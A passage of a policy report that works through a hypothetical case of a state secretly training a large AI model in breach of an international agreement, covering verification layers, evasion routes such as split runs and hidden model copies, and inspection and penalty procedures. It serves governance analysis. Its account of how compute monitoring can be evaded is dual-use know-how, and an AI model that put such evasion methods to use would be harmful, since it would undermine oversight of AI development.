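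California can combine these options. The most promising sequence is to keep the suit going and ask the judge early for the incident list and for proof that every victim has been notified. Once Bonta has read the list, he could offer a settlement that the court enters as a judgment, with a fixed suspended penalty and two years of access for the assessors. The parties would agree that a serious breach brings in a monitor chosen by the court, which would give OpenAI a reason to keep the assessors it chose itself.

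## A worked case: a state that breaks an AI agreement

California can ask a judge to make OpenAI hand over its list of incidents, but a government that suspects another of breaking an AI agreement has no such judge to ask. The suspected government can also keep inspectors out of its data centres. The case below is hypothetical because, as of early December 2026, no binding international agreement on AI provides for inspections.

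The United States and China have come closest. At a September summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November. The terms described in Wu (2026), *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, do not include inspections. The White House statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) promises only to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to establish the channel. The two governments were still developing the channel in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. Later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI, though Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work.

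A wider treaty looks further off. Singapore proposed a UN framework convention in late September (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*), days after Trump told the UN that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024, but the convention relies on governments' own reports and has no inspectors.

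### The secret run

Suppose Country A and Country B agree to declare in advance any training run above 10^26 operations, which is California's threshold, and to admit inspectors to data centres large enough to carry out such a run. Both can keep developing AI, but each gets warning of what the other is about to build. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) analyses a very similar agreement between the United States and China.

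Somebody in Country B then trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations on 50,000 chips, in a data centre that B declared as serving customers with existing models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calculates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about a week to perform 10^22 operations. At that rate the secret run takes about 70 days, and Country A notices it on day 50.

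Country A therefore has 20 days before the model is finished. Daley argues that a regime that detects a training run only after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning". The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state up to ten days to answer a request for clarification, which would use up half the time left.

### What Country A can see without help

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors two tasks. They must check that the declared uses of AI chips are what the state claims, and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. The paper describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do both tasks alone.

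| Layer | What it could show about the secret run | If Country B stops cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | A record of what the chips were doing | B holds the chips and can withhold the record |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Traffic that doesn't match the declared work | B can unplug them, though A would notice |
| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | More computing than B declared | B can unplug them, though A would notice |
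| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who know of the run | Reports can still arrive, but inspectors lose regular contact with staff |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Interviews end |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, human sources, hacked systems | Continues |

A complete refusal by Country B leaves only intelligence gathering unaffected. The three technical layers aren't ready in any case, because engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of the equipment. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that physical inspections can often substitute for immature technology, but Country B can refuse those too.

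Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, suppliers' records and public information as useful supplements that a determined state could evade. In this case, satellites would show a building that Country A already knows about. Power use might suggest training, but Scher and Thiergart expect it to be hard to tell training from other work by such signals unless inspectors can see some of the code. So Country A would have good grounds for suspicion but probably no proof.

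Its best hope of proof is someone involved who talks, because large models take many people to build. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. In a declared data centre, the researchers, the officials who ordered the run and the staff who manage the chips would all know something about it. A hidden data centre would add builders, chip suppliers and accountants. Country B therefore needs fewer accomplices if it cheats inside a declared site, but it has to fool any monitoring equipment there. Baker and colleagues add that the number of people who could talk will fall as AI automates more of the work.

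Country B could also divide the run among, say, ten sites of 5,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart worry about this kind of training and recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding secret data centres.

### Responding to ambiguous signs

When the evidence is inconclusive, Baker and colleagues propose five responses, starting with the mildest. Country A can ask for clarification, which takes almost no effort. It can then investigate the suspect site more intensively, for example by checking a larger random sample of its chips' work. This also gives Country B a reason to keep good records, since poor records lead to more inspections.

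More intrusive checks come next. Automated tests might normally show inspectors only whether a site complies, to protect commercial and military secrets. The two sides could first let the tests reveal more, then allow B's own employees to examine the declarations, and finally let A's inspectors read the code. B may have honest reasons to resist. Daley explains that inspectors checking a training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its chips and which sites do military work. He wants monitoring systems that let the inspected state confirm exactly what was collected and kept, but he concedes that nobody knows whether this can work against a hostile government.

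In an extreme case, Country A could demand that B turn off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. At $2 per chip per hour, the rental price Baker and colleagues use in their estimates, idling 50,000 chips costs $2.4 million a day, or about $34 million for two weeks, not counting the harm to customers who lose service. A could offer to pay that sum if inspectors find nothing, which would make the demand easier to accept and show that A takes its own evidence seriously. But a pause covers only the chips A knows about.

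Scher and Thiergart describe a cheaper restriction. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. Engineers could keep fast connections within groups of 128 chips and make the connections between groups very slow. The data centre could then still serve customers but could not easily train a large model. Inspectors would need physical access to check the cables, but they wouldn't have to read any code.

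The last response is a partial penalty, or a penalty applied with some probability. If Country A thinks there is a 40 percent chance that B cheated, it might impose 40 percent of the usual penalty. Otherwise B could commit a series of ambiguous violations without ever being penalized. This approach would sometimes punish an innocent state, so A should choose a penalty it can reverse, such as a temporary hold on chip exports.

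### A company's breach or the government's

Country B's government may not have known about the run. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement makes each government responsible for every developer in its territory, so B is in breach either way, but the right response depends on whether the government was involved. If a company hid the run from the government, the government may need technical help, which is the remedy Chayes and Chayes favour. If a ministry ordered the run, the penalty has to outweigh what B gained, by the reasoning of Downs and colleagues.

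An engineer's tip can prove that the run happened without proving who ordered it. Country B's conduct after A complains is better evidence of whether its government was responsible. A government that didn't know about the run has reason to stop it, preserve the logs and admit inspectors. A guilty government can do the same and blame a company, so inspectors should also ask for records made before the complaint, such as contracts for chips and electricity, and find out who paid.

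Daley raises the harder case of a run split between firms. If four companies each performed 7.5 × 10^25 operations towards the same model, each would be below the threshold, and only somebody who could see all four would know the total was three times the threshold. The agreement should therefore count computing by model and make the government responsible for adding it up.

The draft requires a government that discovers an unauthorised run to report and halt it, but promises no leniency for doing so. A safe harbour would help here for the same reason it helps with companies. If B reported and stopped a company's run before A complained, A could treat the report as a late declaration.

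### How the 2025 draft handles breaches

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. Few governments would accept such limits today, as the draft's sponsors acknowledge. The draft's breach clauses are still useful because they are specific.

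A government with a concern notifies the suspected state, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation doesn't resolve the concern, the complaint goes to an Executive Council, which can order a challenge inspection, meaning one at a site the inspected state did not choose. The state must open the site within 24 hours, and meanwhile officials may search people and vehicles leaving it. If every step went smoothly, inspectors could enter Country B's data centre about a week after A complained, with roughly 13 days of training left, but the draft sets no deadline for the Council's decisions.

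If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls protective actions. These include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres.

The Council's first members would be the United States and China, and its decisions would need both. If Country B were one of them, it could block the inspection and the finding against itself, as Russia blocked penalties for Syria. But a government with credible evidence may take protective actions without the Council's approval, and the Council reviews them afterwards. So the two most important parties could veto moderate responses to their own violations, but not an air strike. The draft expects governments to try measures such as trade sanctions first, except in an emergency.

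This is more dangerous because the draft treats any unauthorised run above its limits as aimed at superintelligence. A university that used a few dozen chips for a week without approval could, on paper, give a foreign government grounds for a protective action. The requirement that strikes be necessary and proportionate ought to prevent that, but the assumption about intent leaves the accused little chance to explain.

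A reversed vote, like the one that brought back the UN sanctions on Iran, would fix much of this. A credible complaint could automatically trigger extra monitoring unless both Council members agreed to stop it. But the United States and China would have to accept for themselves a procedure that the great powers designed for a weaker state.

A strike would also destroy the logs that could show who ordered the run. It would probably end inspections, as the bombing of Iran's enrichment sites did, and it would miss any copy of the model stored elsewhere.

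### When the only penalty is that others stop complying

Country A and Country B could do without a council and agree that if one cheats, the other may stop complying. Treaties between rivals often work this way. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari note in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Those inspections had ended long before the United States left the treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations. Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits. The American withdrawal did not bring Russia back into compliance, and it removed the legal limits on both countries.

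The threat works only if the violator values the other side's compliance. If Country A stops declaring its own runs, Country B loses its warning of them, but that matters little if B has good spies or believes it is ahead. Country A learns nothing more about B's runs and loses its right to inspect them. In the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, temporary retaliation could sustain only small commitments. Declaring a run is a fairly small commitment, so retaliation might be enough to protect it. A limit on training is a much larger one, because a secret run could put the cheat months ahead.

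Daley suggests penalties that do not reduce what each side can see, such as tougher inspections and suspending access to each other's markets. If Country A wants to retaliate in kind, it can do so in proportion. Country B concealed its run for 50 days, so A could declare its next run 50 days late and then return to normal.

The 2025 draft also makes it hard for the victim of a breach to leave. Any withdrawing state must give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, either surrender its large clusters of AI chips or disable them. Scher and colleagues wrote this rule to stop a state from leaving in order to race ahead, but it would also apply to Country A if A left because B had cheated. An agreement needs a separate clause for suspending obligations after a proven breach.

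### Why chemical disarmament is a poor guide

Ships had to remove Syria's 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, and inspectors could count what left. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and Baker and colleagues cite a price of $90 for a drive that size. Country B could hand over the model, delete it in front of inspectors and keep a hidden copy, and no inspection could prove that it hadn't kept one.

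Chips are easier to count, but inspectors can't treat them as contraband. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Confiscating 50,000 chips would also shut down any hospital or business services running on them. Inspectors examining a model also have to judge whether its abilities are dangerous, which is much harder than identifying a chemical.

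Inspections also can't remove all the benefits of a secret run. Even if Country B deleted every copy of the model, its researchers would remember which methods worked and could repeat the run faster. B might also have already used the model to write software or find weaknesses in other countries' networks. Deleting a model may therefore come too late to prevent harm, unlike destroying a nerve agent before anyone uses it.

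Delay would therefore do more harm under an AI agreement. Syria finished destroying its declared chemicals late, but the deal still removed most of the danger, whereas Country B would finish its model 20 days after A complained. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical inspectors' procedures from 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so negotiators would have to keep revising the inspection rules.

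Country A should therefore first ask B to stop the run and keep the partly trained model inside one building, because A has little chance of confirming that B surrendered a finished model. Scher and Thiergart recommend strong security to keep a model's weights in a data centre, and close monitoring of the site. Running a model for millions of users takes many chips, so counting chips still limits what B can do with a hidden copy.

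### Who asks for the inspection

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification mechanisms in treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database at Uppsala University. They report that formal challenge inspections "historically go uninvoked when a violator has a great-power patron". Syria, which Russia backed, fits this pattern. But the study gives no counts, and Baker and colleagues note that no state has ever carried out a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. With no inspections to compare, the convention's record can't show whether patrons were the reason. Governments may also have feared exposing their intelligence sources or being challenged in return.

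Another team, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, used the same database in *Who Watches?* and found that international bodies conduct 9 of the 13 challenge mechanisms but only 21 percent of all mechanisms. In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. This suggests that negotiators preferred a neutral body for the most hostile inspections, though there are only 13 challenge mechanisms, and the figures describe what negotiators wrote into treaties, not how often the mechanisms were used.

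Country B is a great power and needs no patron, so the finding matters more if B's company rents 50,000 chips in a smaller country that B protects. Third countries might suspect a breach but decide that accusing B's ally isn't worth the trouble.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers, under which unusual computing activity would prompt an inspection without one government having to accuse another. The system would monitor electricity data, chip exports and patterns in the use of cloud services. False alarms are the main difficulty. If the system checked 200 data centres every week, it would make 10,400 checks a year, and a false alarm rate of 1 percent would lead to 104 needless inspections. The 2025 draft allows 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If all 200 sites were in one country, the false alarm rate would have to stay below 0.2 percent to keep false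 alarms from using up the allowance. It would be better if a first alarm sent an automatic request for an explanation and an inspection followed only if the anomaly continued.

Automatic triggers also need data that the inspected state can withhold or falsify. A missing data feed should therefore count as an alarm.

### Day 1, week 2 and month 3

Country A has an engineer's tip and power readings that don't fit the declared work. The table sets out a response, assuming the two governments have agreed to some version of the procedures above.

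| Time | Country A demands | Country A offers | Grounds for ending the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | An explanation within five days; no training at the site and no copying of models or deletion of logs meanwhile | Secrecy; treatment as a late declaration if B stops the run and names who was responsible | None |
| Week 2 | Entry within 24 hours; slow connections between groups of chips; staff interviews and purchase records | A visit to one of A's own sites on the same terms; payment for the pause if inspectors find nothing | B refuses every form of access and the suspect activity continues |
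| Month 3 | The model for testing; permanent monitoring of the site; idle chips; penalties for whoever ordered the run | An end date for the extra measures; the return of any suspended trade | A second secret run, or proof that the government ordered the first and is still hiding others |

**Day 1.** Country A should ask about the power readings without mentioning the tip, because a question that only an insider could have prompted might expose the engineer. It should complain in private, since a government that has publicly denied a violation finds it harder to blame a company later. It should also keep declaring its own runs, because stopping now would give B an excuse before anyone had seen the evidence.

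If Country B doesn't stop the run while it prepares its answer, A loses a quarter of its remaining time. A should therefore request the halt separately from the explanation, and should accept a halt that B describes as routine maintenance. A's aim on the first day is to keep B from finishing the model, and it can seek an admission later.

**Week 2.** The model is now about six days from completion. If Country B has stopped the run, A has time to negotiate over which inspectors enter and what they may read. If B insists that the site only serves customers, A can test that claim by asking B to accept the slow connections, which would hardly affect that business. A refusal would be strong evidence against the claim, though B might refuse because it fears that inspectors handling its cables would install something.

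Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself, much as the draft settlement with the AI company does. Country A could then suspend chip exports and delay its own declarations. Country A should keep the incident channel open, since a state that has just trained a powerful model in secret may soon need to report an accident with it.

**Month 3.** If the run continued, Country B has had the finished model for about ten weeks, and A should assume that copies exist. A could at least learn what it now faces by testing the model. As a penalty, B could leave 50,000 chips idle for 70 days, matching the computing used in the secret run. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost B about $168 million, which is probably less than the model is worth to it, so A would need to add trade measures. It could lift them as B complied.

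If records show that a company deceived Country B's government, Country A should ask for much less. B could prosecute the company and accept monitors at its data centres for a year or two. A would lose a cooperative partner if it treated B's government like one that had lied.

Whether to end the agreement depends on what Country A gives up by staying. Under an agreement to declare training runs, A gives up only some secrecy, and the inspectors may still see more than A's spies could alone. A should usually stay even after a serious breach, with more monitoring and some of its own obligations suspended. Under a limit on training, however, a country that complies falls further behind a cheat every month, so one proven secret run that B's government ordered, followed by a refusal to accept inspectors, would justify ending the limit. Country A could still keep the inspections and the incident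 channel if the negotiators had written them as a separate agreement.
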